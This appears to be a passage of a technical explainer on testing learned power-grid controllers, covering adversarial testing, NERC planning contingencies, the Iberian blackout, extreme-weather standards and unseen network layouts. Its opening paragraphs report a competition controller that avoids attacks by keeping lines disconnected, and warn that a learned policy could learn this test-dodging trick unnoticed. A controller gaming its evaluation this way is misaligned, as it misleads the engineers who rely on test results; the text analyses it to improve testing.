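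A controller can also pass a test by preventing it from taking place. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg et al., 2026) describes an entry in a 2026 L2RPN competition on a 118-bus grid. The controller uses optimisation and simulation rather than a learned policy. The competition's opponent attacks lines in three regions, but it cancels an attack if any line it may target in that region is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region whenever loading allows.

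Over 764 scenarios, the controller faced 62 attacks with this trick and 2,378 without it. It completed 706 scenarios with the trick and 679 without. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that these attack counts measure exposure, not how well the controller withstands an attack. They add that an opponent able to target other lines could exploit the grid's lost redundancy. A learned policy could learn the same trick in training without anyone noticing, because the reward would favour it. Testers should therefore report how many attacks took place as well as how many scenarios the policy survived.

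Testers could measure how sensitive a search is by running it on policies with deliberately planted faults. If the search misses those faults, it provides very little evidence when it finds no faults in the real policy. A search that does find them provides some evidence, though not proof, that the real policy has no faults of the same kind when it finds none there.

### Why retraining calls for new tests

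Once a search has found failures, developers can add them to the training scenarios, a practice called adversarial training. Pan and colleagues did this with KAIST on the larger grid. After training with the learned opponent, the policy survived all ten undisturbed scenarios and lasted an average of 333 steps against that type of opponent, up from 46 but still well short of 864. Training with random outages raised survival against random outages from 65 steps to 102, but the resulting policy lasted only 24 steps against the learned opponent.

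*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) gives a clearer example from a 123-bus distribution grid. The policy sets voltage equipment once an hour, and two testers alter its voltage readings. One tester takes a single gradient step and the other takes 20 smaller ones. Over 50 simulated days, a policy trained against the single-step tester had no voltage violations with that tester but 257 with the 20-step tester. A policy trained against the 20-step tester, the stronger of the two, had none with either. This shows that the retraining worked on a known test, but a different tester might still cause violations.

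Repeated rounds of retraining can also undo earlier progress. Quick and colleagues alternated between training the wind farm controller and training a new tester against it. By the sixth round the controller could no longer handle ordinary sensor noise, and by the ninth it performed poorly even with accurate sensors. The testers deteriorated too, and later ones misled a conventional controller less than the first had. The best controller, from the seventh round, still produced about 8% more power than the baseline in its worst case, while the two controllers it was compared with lost 32% and 39% in theirs.

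Because retraining produces a new policy, developers have to repeat the old tests and train a new tester against it. The paired search that compared ACAS X with TCAS is suited to testing retrained policies. It would run the old policy in one simulator and the retrained policy in another, and search directly for scenarios that only the retrained policy fails.

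## How do planning contingencies become a test suite?

An adversarial search is fitted to one policy, so two policies that each survived a search may have faced quite different outages. Engineers also need a fixed list of tests to set a minimum that every policy must meet. Grid planners already have one in Table 1 of *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001-5.1), a standard that took effect in July 2023. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes this and the other reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids.

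The standard requires tests of grid plans, not of control software. Every year, planners simulate the listed events on models of the grid at peak and off-peak load. If the simulated grid violates a limit, they must plan a remedy, such as a new line or a remedial action scheme. If the models include a learned policy, the same simulations test that policy.

### The categories

For any event, the standard accepts that customers lose power if a fault disconnects their only supply. The last column shows whether planners may also let other customers lose power, for example through deliberate load shedding.

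| Category | Starting condition | Event | Fault type | May other customers lose power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Normal | None | None | No |
| P1 | Normal | Loss of a generator, line, transformer, shunt device or DC pole | Three-phase (DC pole: one-phase) | No* |
| P2 | Normal | Line opens at one end | None | No* |
| P2 | Normal | Fault on a bus section or inside a breaker | One-phase | Only at 300 kV or below (bus-tie breaker: yes) |
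| P3 | Generator lost, then system adjusted | Same losses as P1 | Same as P1 | No* |
| P4 | Normal | Fault, and a breaker sticks | One-phase | Only at 300 kV or below (bus-tie breaker: yes) |
| P5 | Normal | Fault, and a protection component with no backup fails | One-phase | Only at 300 kV or below |
| P6 | Line, transformer, shunt device or DC pole lost, then system adjusted | Loss of another of these | Three-phase (DC pole: one-phase) | Yes |
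| P7 | Normal | Loss of two circuits on the same towers, or of both poles of a DC line | One-phase | Yes |
| Extreme | Normal, or one element lost with no adjustment | Second loss, or loss of a whole substation, power station or line corridor; wildfire, storm or cyberattack | Mostly three-phase in stability studies | No limit set |

*In limited circumstances, US planners may cut off up to 75 MW.

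A three-phase fault short-circuits all three conductors of a line and is usually the most severe kind. A shunt device is a capacitor or reactor that raises or lowers voltage. A bus section is one of the metal bars in a substation, and a bus-tie breaker joins two of them.

### What counts as a pass

After every event from P1 to P7, the grid must remain stable, without cascading or splitting into unplanned islands. All equipment must stay within its ratings, and voltages must settle within limits. In the seconds after a fault, voltage must also recover fast enough and power oscillations must die away at an acceptable rate. After a single loss in P1, no generator may fall out of step with the rest of the grid. From P2 to P7, a generator may fall out of step if the resulting power swings don't trip other transmission equipment.

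The standard gives no number for several of these limits, so planners set their own voltage limits, damping criteria and definition of instability. For a learned policy, they should set these before the tests, or they could end up choosing limits that the policy happens to meet.

An emergency load-shedding policy can keep the grid running and still break the rules on load. Suppose a policy prevents a voltage collapse by cutting off 200 MW after the loss of one line. It fails P1, because the grid should survive that loss without cutting off other customers. The same action could pass in P6 or P7.

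For extreme events, planners must study the effects. If they find a cascade, they must also evaluate ways to make it less likely or less damaging, but they don't have to prevent it.

### Running the table on a policy

The table could become a test procedure with five steps:

1. Run the policy for a simulated day without outages, at peak and off-peak load, and check the limits throughout. This covers P0. Save the states that the policy produces.
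2. From each saved state, apply an event and disconnect everything that the protection relays would disconnect. Keep the failed elements out of service for the rest of the run.
3. Simulate the first seconds with a dynamic model, including any part of the system under test that is fast enough to respond.
4. Let a slower policy act at its usual interval, then check ratings and voltages.
5. For P3 and P6, apply the second loss after the policy has made its adjustments, and repeat steps 3 and 4.

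The tests have to start from the grid states the policy produces, because a topology policy moves switches from their positions in the planners' model. Omnes and colleagues did this for ten line losses when they checked the L2RPN policies. A fault on a bus section disconnects everything attached to it, so when the policy moves a line from one busbar to another, it also changes the P2 and P4 events at that substation. Engineers therefore have to rebuild the event list for each saved topology.

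NERC allows planned switching and redispatch after an event if operators can complete them within the time the equipment ratings allow. If a line can carry an emergency load for 15 minutes, a policy that acts every five minutes has at most three decisions to relieve it. If an operator takes ten minutes to approve each action, the policy has only one decision.

Every category except P0 has stability requirements. Grid2Op calculates a new steady state for each five-minute step, so it can check line loadings after an outage, but not whether generators stay synchronized, voltage recovers in time or oscillations die away. A Grid2Op run can therefore show that a policy fails in any category, but it can't show on its own that a policy passes P1 to P7.

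The gap is widest for P4 and P5. These categories are dangerous because a failed breaker or relay lets a short circuit last longer. A steady-state simulator can remove the extra elements that eventually disconnect, but it doesn't model how long the fault lasts. It may calculate a healthy final state that the real grid would never reach because its generators would already have lost synchronism.

### The pause in P3 and P6

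In P3 and P6 contingencies, operators adjust the system between the first loss and the second. A learned policy controlling the grid makes those adjustments instead, so the second loss directly tests its choices.

Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 180 MW into a city. If one trips, the other two carry 90 MW each. Neither is overloaded, so a policy whose training penalised only current overloads may do nothing. If a second line then trips, the last one has to carry 180 MW and will probably trip too. After the first trip, a better policy would bring another 80 MW of generation online inside the city before a second line could fail. The two remaining lines would then carry 50 MW each, and either could carry the full 100 MW if the other tripped.

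P6 permits load shedding after the second loss, but a line at 180% of its rating may trip long before a policy that acts every five minutes can respond. The first policy passes a steady-state P1 test but fails P6.

The extreme events include the same pairs of outages without the pause for adjustments between them. Engineers can run each pair with and without the pause, at the same demand, to measure the effect of the adjustments. If the grid survives only with the pause, the adjustments prevented a failure, and if it survives only without the pause, they caused one.

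### Does the standard already cover learned controllers?

Under Requirement R4 of TPL-001-5.1, planners must simulate the expected automatic operation of devices that control the grid dynamically. Its examples include power system stabilisers, DC line controllers and the exciters that regulate generator voltage. Requirement R3 has a matching rule for steady-state studies, and its examples include tap-changing transformers and switched capacitors.

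Neither list of examples is exhaustive, so the rules arguably cover a learned policy that sets voltages or sheds load on its own. They don't fit a topology policy that only recommends actions to an operator, because recommending isn't automatic operation. The recommended actions would enter the study as planned adjustments.

Even where R4 applies, it requires less than a learned policy needs. An engineer can use a capacitor's voltage setting to predict when it will switch on, but a neural network has no such setting, and knowing its action in one state may not help much in predicting its action in a slightly different one. A simplified model is often good enough for a conventional device, but for a learned policy, planners would need the actual policy in their simulation software, including its filters and fallback rules.

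The standard also lets planners reuse a study for up to five years, or longer with a technical justification, if the system hasn't materially changed. It doesn't specify whether retraining a controller is a material change, but planners should treat it as one because it can alter the policy's response to any event on the list.

### Choosing among millions of outages

A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single outages, 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. On a grid with no controller, losing line A and then line B usually leads to the same steady state as losing B and then A. A learned policy may respond differently depending on which line fails first, so engineers have to test both orders of each pair, for a total of 999,000 sequences.

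If each dynamic simulation takes a minute, 1,000 processors can run all the ordered pairs from one starting state in about 17 hours. The triples from that state would take 115 days, even if order didn't matter. Running the ordered pairs from one starting state for each hour of a day would take more than two weeks.

NERC therefore lets planners test only the events they expect to have more severe effects, as long as they can give their reasons. They also have to coordinate with neighbouring planners, since an outage across a boundary can affect their own grid. The standard doesn't prescribe a method for ranking events. A common method uses a fast approximate power flow to estimate how heavily each outage loads the remaining lines, and then simulates the worst outages in full.

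This ranking can miss the cases that are hard for a policy. Suppose outage A pushes a line to 120% of its rating, so it ranks near the top. The policy was trained on many such overloads and relieves this one. Outage B leaves every line below 90% and ranks near the bottom, but it produces a pattern of measurements unlike those in training. The policy responds by splitting a substation, which pushes a line to 110%. A list based on the uncontrolled grid would include A and leave out B.

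The standard also lets planners assume that a grid that passes with a three-phase fault would pass with a milder one-phase fault at the same place. That is reasonable for conventional equipment, but a learned load-shedding policy might respond correctly to a deep voltage dip and wrongly to a shallow one, so engineers have to test both faults.

In Pan and colleagues' tests, the KAIST policy lasted far longer against an opponent trained on a different policy. This also suggests that the worst outages differ from one controller to another.

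A better list would start with every outage of a single component, simulated with the policy acting and ranked by the smallest margin in each run. For pairs of outages, engineers could combine the top pairs from the conventional and closed-loop rankings with a random sample of the rest. The random sample would test the rankings, which would be useless for that policy if low-ranked pairs failed about as often as high-ranked ones.

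### One to five failures on a small grid

On a small grid, engineers don't have to select which contingencies to test. Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested every combination of one to five line failures on a 14-bus grid with 20 lines. Their controller acts repeatedly in a closed loop, using a learned general policy while all lines are below a loading threshold and a learned critical policy when any line exceeds it.

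They made the tests harsher by raising the load by 25% and adding an opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines. The scores below appear to be the average number of time steps survived, out of 100.

| Initial line failures | Combinations | With the controller | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 95.10 | 70.20 |
| 2 | 190 | 98.97 | 37.45 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 99.05 | 15.28 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 99.13 | 4.56 |
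| 5 | 15,504 | 99.11 | 0.93 |

The controller clearly outperforms an uncontrolled grid. Strangely, it scores lowest on single failures, where the uncontrolled grid scores highest. The small number of cases may explain this. If 19 of the 20 runs lasted all 100 steps and one lasted only two, the average would be exactly 95.10. The opponent caused further outages in these runs, so an early blackout doesn't mean the controller would fail P1. But P1 requires the grid to survive each single failure, and the average can be 95 even if the grid doesn't survive one of them.

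Losing five lines was also, surprisingly, no harder for the controller than losing two. This may be because the controller reconnected them. Grid2Op lets policies reconnect lines, and Peter and Korkali describe no rule that keeps failed lines out of service. A policy can't repair a fallen tower, so step 2 of the procedure keeps failed elements disconnected.

Under the paper's formula, the opponent disconnects every line whenever no line is heavily loaded. No controller could survive that, so the opponent in the experiment must have worked differently. The study also measured survival in a steady-state simulator, so it provides no evidence on damping, voltage recovery or whether generators stay in step.

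### When the policy acts wrongly or not at all

P4 and P5 cover breakers and relays that fail when the grid needs them. A test suite should treat the learned policy the same way, as PRC-012-2, NERC's standard for remedial action schemes, already does for those schemes. Engineers could repeat each severe event with the policy in four faulty conditions:

- It takes no action, as if its communication link had failed.
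- It acts one interval late.
- It acts on measurements from before the event.
- It takes the most harmful action that its filters allow.

The first condition shows how much the grid has come to depend on the policy. Operators might allow heavier flows because the policy can usually relieve an overload within minutes. If a substation fault disconnects a line and also cuts off the policy's measurements, the grid loses both the line and the controller that made the heavier flows acceptable. Testing the two failures separately would miss their combined effect.

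The last condition needs more simulations. If a policy can choose among 200 switching actions, combining each with 1,000 single outages gives 200,000 cases per starting state. At a minute each, 1,000 processors would finish in under three and a half hours. The results show the most damage one wrong decision can do from those states. Because they don't depend on the neural network's weights, they remain valid after retraining as long as the grid, the available actions and the filters stay the same.

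In the example with three lines into a city, the worst action after the first loss is to open one of the two remaining lines. If this causes a cascade in simulation, engineers can block the action with a filter or remove it from the policy's options.

### Would the list have contained the Iberian blackout?

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. The official investigation provides a real sequence of events to compare with the planning categories, although it concerns conventional equipment and human operators rather than a learned policy. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that the regional coordination analysis had found no violations of the N-1 rule before the collapse.

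In the half hour before the collapse, the grid went through two episodes of oscillation. Operators damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that these measures also raised the voltage. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose further. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the association of European transmission operators, gives the sequence that followed:

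- **12:32:57:** 355 MW of generation trips in Granada.
- **12:33:16:** 727 MW trips in Badajoz.
- **12:33:17:** 928 MW trips across five provinces.
- **12:33:19:** Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe.
- **12:33:21:** The AC lines to France and Morocco have disconnected.

Each trip removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power. This raised the voltage again and tripped more plants.

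NERC's standard doesn't apply in Spain, but its list would have included the start of this sequence. The Granada trip disconnected a transformer, which is a P1 event, and 355 MW is much less than the output of a large nuclear unit. The loss of a second plant before any adjustment is on the extreme list, but no row includes the whole sequence.

Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) counts the events up to N-12 and argues that they exceeded what the N-1 rule covers. Red Eléctrica operates the Spanish transmission grid, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its count includes the oscillations, some generators' failure to absorb enough reactive power, and trips caused by earlier trips. Under TPL-001-5.1, trips that follow from the first event are part of its outcome, and a cascade means the grid has failed.

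A grid with 1,000 elements has about 2 × 10²⁷ combinations of 12 outages, so nobody could build a test suite that covers the Iberian sequence by listing them all. But a simulation of the Granada trip could have produced the rest of the sequence if it had started from the right state and modelled the other plants correctly.

An ordinary planning model probably wouldn't have done so. Red Eléctrica acknowledges in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that its daily calculations assumed every plant met its obligations. Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the trips didn't comply with requirements. Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have withstood. According to Enlit, the investigation also found that plants had fallen short of their expected reactive power before that day, so planners had some reason to test the assumption.

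TPL-001-5.1 partly covers these problems. It specifically requires planners to simulate generators tripping on low voltage, but high-voltage trips are covered only by the general requirement to simulate whatever the protection system would disconnect. Planners must also run sensitivity cases, in which they can vary reactive power capability. The investigators' simulations showed that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade, so a case with reduced capability might have revealed the danger. But planners can meet the requirement by varying something else, such as demand.

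The pass criteria could also have hidden the problem. According to an extract from the final report, reposted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), voltage in Spain was above 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds. Europe's incident classification counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so a test with the same threshold would record no voltage violation before the blackout.

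The collapse came 27 seconds after the Granada trip, so a learned policy that acts every five minutes could have made at most one decision in between. It would mainly have influenced events in the preceding half hour, when the operators' measures reduced the oscillations but raised the voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning and warns that rapid switching can outpace the tools that check contingencies. EPRI is a research institute, and two Spanish electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review. A topology policy could also outpace those tools, so its actions need a new contingency check before they take effect.

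The automatic load-shedding schemes worked as designed, but Red Eléctrica explains that disconnecting demand raised the voltage further. Faster shedding therefore wouldn't necessarily have helped. A load-shedding policy trained only on low-voltage emergencies might also disconnect demand when voltage is already high, and a test suite with only low-voltage cases wouldn't reveal this.

Engineers could add such cases by repeating the P1 events with less reactive power absorption than the rules require and with some relays set to trip too early. The extreme events in TPL-001-5.1 already cover cascades of this kind, because they include any event that could cause a wide disturbance based on operating experience. That experience now extends beyond Iberia to a blackout in North Macedonia, which another ENTSO-E investigation attributed to overvoltage, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

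## How is extreme weather tested?

Most events on the planning list begin with a single fault on a grid in normal condition. Extreme weather can disable dozens of power plants before any such fault occurs. A cold spell raises demand for heating and freezes equipment at power plants. A heatwave raises demand for cooling and reduces both the output of many plants and the power that lines can safely carry. Engineers who test a learned policy therefore can't treat these outages as independent.

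### Outages with a shared cause

Suppose a region has four power plants, and each is out of service on 5% of winter days. If the outages are independent, the chance that all four are out on a given winter day is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. Now suppose 1% of winter days are severely cold, and each plant has a 50% chance of being out on those days. The chance of losing all four is then about 0.01 × 0.5⁴, or 1 in 1,600. This is 100 times as high, even though each plant can still be out on only 5% of winter days overall.

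The gap widens with more plants. With 20 plants and the same rates, independent outages would disable eight or more on about one winter day in 350,000. With the shared cause, that many outages would occur on about one winter day in 115, and demand would also be unusually high on most of those days.

The RL2Grid benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues represents unforeseen events, such as bad weather, by disconnecting a random line. A policy can score well on it without being tested on a dozen related outages during record demand.

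### Winter Storm Uri

Texas and the south-central United States faced that combination in February 2021. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, investigated the outages with NERC. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), describes a grid run by people and conventional equipment, not by a learned policy.

Over 13 days, 1,045 generating units had 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failed starts. Freezing equipment caused 44.2% of them and fuel problems caused 31.4%, mostly because the supply of natural gas fell. Mechanical and electrical faults, which became more common as temperatures dropped, caused another 21%.

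ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, set a winter demand record of 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February. A few hours later, plants began to fail in large numbers. Operators ordered the first 1,000 MW of load shedding at 1:20 a.m., but the frequency kept falling. At one point they had nine minutes to stop low frequency from tripping about 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid.

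They succeeded, but over the next two days an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable, and operators had to cut off as much as 20,000 MW of demand. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. The inquiry counts at least 210 deaths, and the state health department estimates 246, according to Utility Dive.

### What TPL-008-1 requires

In June 2023, FERC's Order 896 directed NERC to write a planning standard for extreme heat and cold. NERC wrote TPL-008-1, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, which FERC (2025) approved in February 2025. Like TPL-001-5.1, it covers a learned policy only if planners include one in their models.

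Planners first choose which weather to test. NERC has divided North America into zones with similar weather, and the planners in each zone must agree on one heat event and one cold event. Each event must be among the 20 most extreme in at least 40 years of temperature data, ranked by a three-day average of daily highs or lows across the zone. NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 896 Directives* (2024) explains that planners can choose from a library of events that NERC built from 43 years of weather data, from 1980 to 2022.

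Twenty events in 40 years averages one every two years, so planners can comply by using an event much milder than the worst on record.

For each event, planners build a benchmark case, which models the grid with demand, generation, transmission and transfers between regions adjusted for the temperature. They also build a sensitivity case, which changes at least one of generation, demand or transfers. NERC expects the starting condition to include outages with a shared cause. For example, if the cold has already disabled 30 units, planners test whether the grid can withstand the loss of one more.

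The standard uses only three of the planning categories described earlier: P0 (no fault), P1 (a single loss) and P7 (two circuits on the same towers, or both poles of a DC line). Planners must check the grid's steady state and stability. If a benchmark case fails P0 or P1, they need a plan to correct the problem. If P7 or a sensitivity case shows a risk of instability or cascading, they only have to evaluate and document possible remedies.

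The extreme weather rule on load shedding is looser than the one in TPL-001-5.1. After the loss of a single element (P1), planners may cut off customers whom the loss itself did not disconnect, but if their corrective plan relies on this, they must document the alternatives they considered. A load-shedding policy could therefore pass P1 in a cold snap even if it fails in normal weather.

FERC also told NERC to consider adding probabilities to the standard. NERC decided against it for now because each past event had disabled a different mix of equipment and there was too little data to estimate how outages are related.

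The requirements take effect in stages, with the US dates given by Kang (2025), in *Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, a presentation from ERCOT.

| Date | What planners must do |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Divide up the responsibilities |
| 1 April 2028 | Choose the weather events, build the cases and set the pass criteria |
| 1 April 2030 | Run the studies, plan remedies and share results on request |

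ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) confirms that TPL-008-1 took effect on the first of these dates. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) requires the first full assessment by the last date and a new one at least every five calendar years after that. In Ontario, each stage begins three months later, according to IESO's *Ontario Enforcement Dates for TPL-008-1*. No planner has to run a study under the standard yet.

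### What the standard leaves out

The final text of TPL-008-1 covers only temperature and doesn't require planners to model wind, ice, wildfire or flooding. TPL-001-5.1 still includes wildfires and storms as extreme events, but planners only have to study their effects and possible remedies.

In the week of 7 February, before the worst of Uri's cold arrived, freezing rain and snow iced up wind turbine blades. This icing and gas supply problems were the two main causes of rising outages in Texas and the neighbouring region to the north. Icing is also hard to fix. In NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025), most of the units reporting that they had no commercially viable protection were wind and solar plants, probably because of ice on blades and snow on panels. Planners may include such losses in their starting conditions, but a study based on temperature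 alone can miss them.

A planning case also shows the grid at only one moment, and the accompanying stability study covers only the seconds after a fault. Neither can show whether a policy would drain the batteries on the first cold evening and leave no charge for the second. To test that, engineers need to simulate an episode that lasts as long as the storm.

### From a weather map to a test episode

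Engineers can build such an episode in five steps:

1. Take a weather field, which gives the temperature, wind and precipitation at every point on a map for each hour.
2. Convert it into the demand at each load, the output of each wind and solar plant, and the rating of each line.
3. Give each plant and line an hourly chance of failure that depends on the local weather, and draw outages at random from those chances.
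4. Convert the results to the policy's time step and add the forecasts that operators would have had at the time.
5. Run the policy, and let its actions affect later outages.

The third step gives plant failures a shared cause, the weather. Suppose a region has 40 plants of 500 MW, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing per hour in mild weather and 2% at −15 °C. Over 12 hours, each plant's chance of failing is 1.2% in mild weather and 21.5% in the cold, so the expected loss rises from about 240 MW to 4,300 MW. The random draws are independent once the weather is fixed, but all the plants face the same cold.

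These failure rates are hard to set from a plant's design temperature, because 81% of the freezing failures in Winter Storm Uri happened at temperatures above the unit's stated limit. Two distant plants can also fail together without freezing if they depend on the same frozen gas wells. NERC found too little data to estimate such links, so engineers should run each storm with several sets of failure rates.

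The weather map also has to include neighbouring regions. Texas could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW during Uri. MISO, the grid operator to the east, imported nearly 13,000 MW at the peak because it was warmer further east. Those transfers, together with plant outages, strained MISO's lines so much that its operators had to cut off customers. A topology policy might reroute heavy transfers, but it can't replace 34,000 MW of missing generation, so MISO's part of the storm would be the more informative test.

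Engineers can easily mishandle forecasts in the fourth step. In the L2RPN benchmark used by Krame Kadurha and colleagues, the controller receives a single forecast of demand and renewable output for the next hour. If engineers replace that forecast with what happened in the storm, the controller will have information that no operator had at the time.

The last step matters most for load shedding. When operators cut off customers during Winter Storm Uri, they also cut power to gas facilities that supplied power stations, which reduced the fuel supply further. A simulator that replays a fixed list of outages would not penalise a policy for disconnecting a gas compressor.

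The simulator also has to model frequency, which Grid2Op doesn't. A policy that makes a decision every five minutes could make at most two in the nine minutes that Texas operators had.

It would be fairer to compare the demand the policy cut off with the least an optimiser could have cut, given the same plants and lines, than to require that every customer keep power. No controller could have met that requirement in Texas.

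### Learned controllers in severe weather

*STEMS* (2025) tests a learned controller in heat and cold, but on a group of buildings, a much smaller system than a power grid. Like a grid controller, it manages energy by acting repeatedly in a closed loop. The researchers cut the power in three settings: at random times through the year, during heat waves, and during cold waves. The controller kept more energy in its batteries during extreme weather, which the paper attributes to learned recognition of outage risk. Even with a safety filter, its safety-violation score during outages was between 0.082 and 0.113, where zero means no violations. The tests were fairly mild, since "heat wave" meant 30 °C or above and "cold wave" meant 0 °C or below.

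*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (2026) addresses small local grids. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) is closer to grid operation, with a policy that controls generators. The researchers freeze the policy after training and test it under greater load uncertainty than in training. They don't simulate storms, but engineers could apply the same method to weather by training a policy on mild winters and testing it on severe ones.

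### The limits of replaying old storms

If a policy fails a replay of a real storm, nobody can dismiss the scenario as implausible. Passing a replay is much weaker evidence than failing one, partly because major storms differ so much. The table uses figures from NERC and Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri*.

| Storm | Generation unavailable | Demand cut off by operators |
|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | 61,305 MW | 23,418 MW |
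| Elliott, December 2022 | 90,500 MW | 5,400 MW |
| Arctic storms, January 2025 | 71,022 MW | None |

Winter Storm Elliott disabled more generation than Winter Storm Uri, but the losses were spread across a larger grid, and operators cut off far less demand. A policy that handles one of these storms may not handle the other.

Passing a simulated storm means even less if that storm was in the training data, because the policy may have learned what works in that week. Removing the week from the data helps, but developers who keep adjusting a policy until it passes a test based on Winter Storm Uri are still fitting it to Uri. They should keep some storms entirely out of training and adjustment, and use each for one final test.

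Storm records can also understate demand. At the worst point of Winter Storm Uri, recorded demand in Texas was about 20,000 MW below what customers would have used, because operators had disconnected them. Replaying the recorded demand in a test therefore removes much of the shortage before the policy acts.

The grid has also changed since then. Outages in ERCOT peaked above 30,000 MW in Uri but stayed near 8,000 to 10,000 MW in three later storms, according to figures Power Magazine reports from ERCOT's inspection programme. Replaying the 2021 outages would therefore probably exaggerate how many plants fail in similar cold today. But demand is rising. Across the grids that NERC oversees, expected peak demand for the winter of 2025–26 was 20.2 GW higher than a year earlier, while resources grew by only 9.4 GW. New England's grid operator expects its winter peak to roughly double by 2045,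 mainly because of electric heating and transport.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by replaying the weather instead of the outages, combining the 2021 temperatures with current plants, demand and failure rates. Past weather isn't enough either, because the climate is changing. FERC cites the increasing frequency and intensity of extreme weather and expects NERC to add projections of future weather to its library.

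Winter Storm Fern, in January and February 2026, shows why engineers should also alter recorded storms. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that Texas got through it without an emergency alert, and a joint review announced by FERC found that the national grid performed well. But NERC's president, Jim Robb, told Congress that Fern was a near miss. It was less cold than forecast, and school and business closures reduced demand. He warned that a larger, longer and colder storm might have ended very differently. Engineers can simulate such a storm by lowering Fern's temperatures by a few degrees, adding two days and restoring the demand that the closures removed.

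## What happens on a network layout absent from training?

Storms also change the grid's layout by bringing down lines. Operators change it when they take equipment out for maintenance or connect a new line, and a topology policy changes it with every switch it moves. A learned policy will eventually have to act on a layout that never occurred in its training.

### Why nobody can test every layout

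In a substation with two busbars, each of the n elements (line ends, generators and loads) can connect to either busbar, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements. Swapping the two busbars changes nothing electrically, so only 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these differ. A substation with six elements has 32 arrangements, and 14 such substations have 2⁷⁰ combinations, or about 10²¹. A computer that simulated a million layouts a second would need 37 million years to try them all at a single level of demand. The standard 14-bus grid averages only four elements per substation, which gives 2⁴² combinations, or about 4.4 × 10¹².

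Feasibility rules remove some arrangements, such as those that leave a load on a busbar with no line. For a substation with seven elements, Marchesini and colleagues count 55 possible actions instead of 64. But on their larger grids, a single substation can have more than 65,000 configurations.

Moving between two tested layouts can also take the grid through untested ones. If the layouts differ at five substations and the policy can change only one substation per step, the grid passes through four of the 30 possible intermediate layouts.

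Operators can reduce the number of possible layouts by limiting how far a policy may move from the normal one. On the 14-bus grid, Zetto and colleagues cut 405 switching actions to 203 by removing mirror images, and to 82 with a stricter filter. If a rule allowed at most two of those 82 changes at once, there would be at most 3,404 layouts, or about 71,000 with up to one of the 20 lines out of service. A computer can simulate all of those. But training was fastest and most stable with the 203 actions, and Zetto and colleagues suggest that tighter filters can remove the layouts that would save a badly congested grid.

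### Keeping test layouts out of training

A policy may handle a new combination of familiar switch positions but fail when an unfamiliar line trips, so engineers need to test the two cases separately.

| Test | What to hold out of training | How it can leak in |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations of known switch positions | Whole layouts, with their mirror images | A random split by time step puts the same layout in both training and test data |
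| Unseen outages | Every case in which the chosen line is out, alone or with others | The policy or a simulated opponent disconnects the line during training |
| A different or larger grid | The whole grid, and any grid that shares parts with it | Developers adjust the policy's settings using results from the test grid |

Reinforcement learning has no fixed data set to split into training and test sets, because the policy's actions determine which layouts occur. Developers therefore have to block every training action that leads to a held-out layout and start test episodes from those layouts. The policy may leave the unfamiliar layout with its first action, so testers should also report how many steps it spent there.

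It is easy to overlook that two grids share parts. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, note that the field's 36-substation test grid is a modified piece of the 118-bus grid. A policy trained on one has therefore already been trained on much of the other.

Recent papers on topology control mostly hold out only time series of demand and generation. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) tested closed-loop policies on the 14-bus grid, and the best completed 96.7% of the test episodes. Zetto and colleagues, and Dogoulis and Cordy, also tested on new episodes of the grid used in training, so none of these scores measures performance on a held-out layout.

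### Why a graph network can run on a new grid

A conventional neural network takes a fixed-length list of numbers as input, in which the twelfth number might always be the loading of line 12. If engineers add a substation, the list becomes too long and the neural network can't run. If only the grid's connections change, it still runs, but the patterns it learned may no longer hold.

A graph neural network takes the grid's connections as an input. Each node, such as a busbar, starts with its own measurements. In every layer, the network combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after five layers information has travelled up to five connections. All the nodes share the same weights, so the network can run on a grid of any size.

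A graph neural network can still be badly wrong on a layout absent from training. Suppose one of its layers adds 0.2 times the sum of the neighbours' values to each node's own value, and all the values are 1. If nodes in the training grid have two to four neighbours, the results lie between 1.4 and 1.8. A hub with 12 neighbours on a new grid produces 3.4, far outside the next layer's training range, but the neural network outputs an action anyway.

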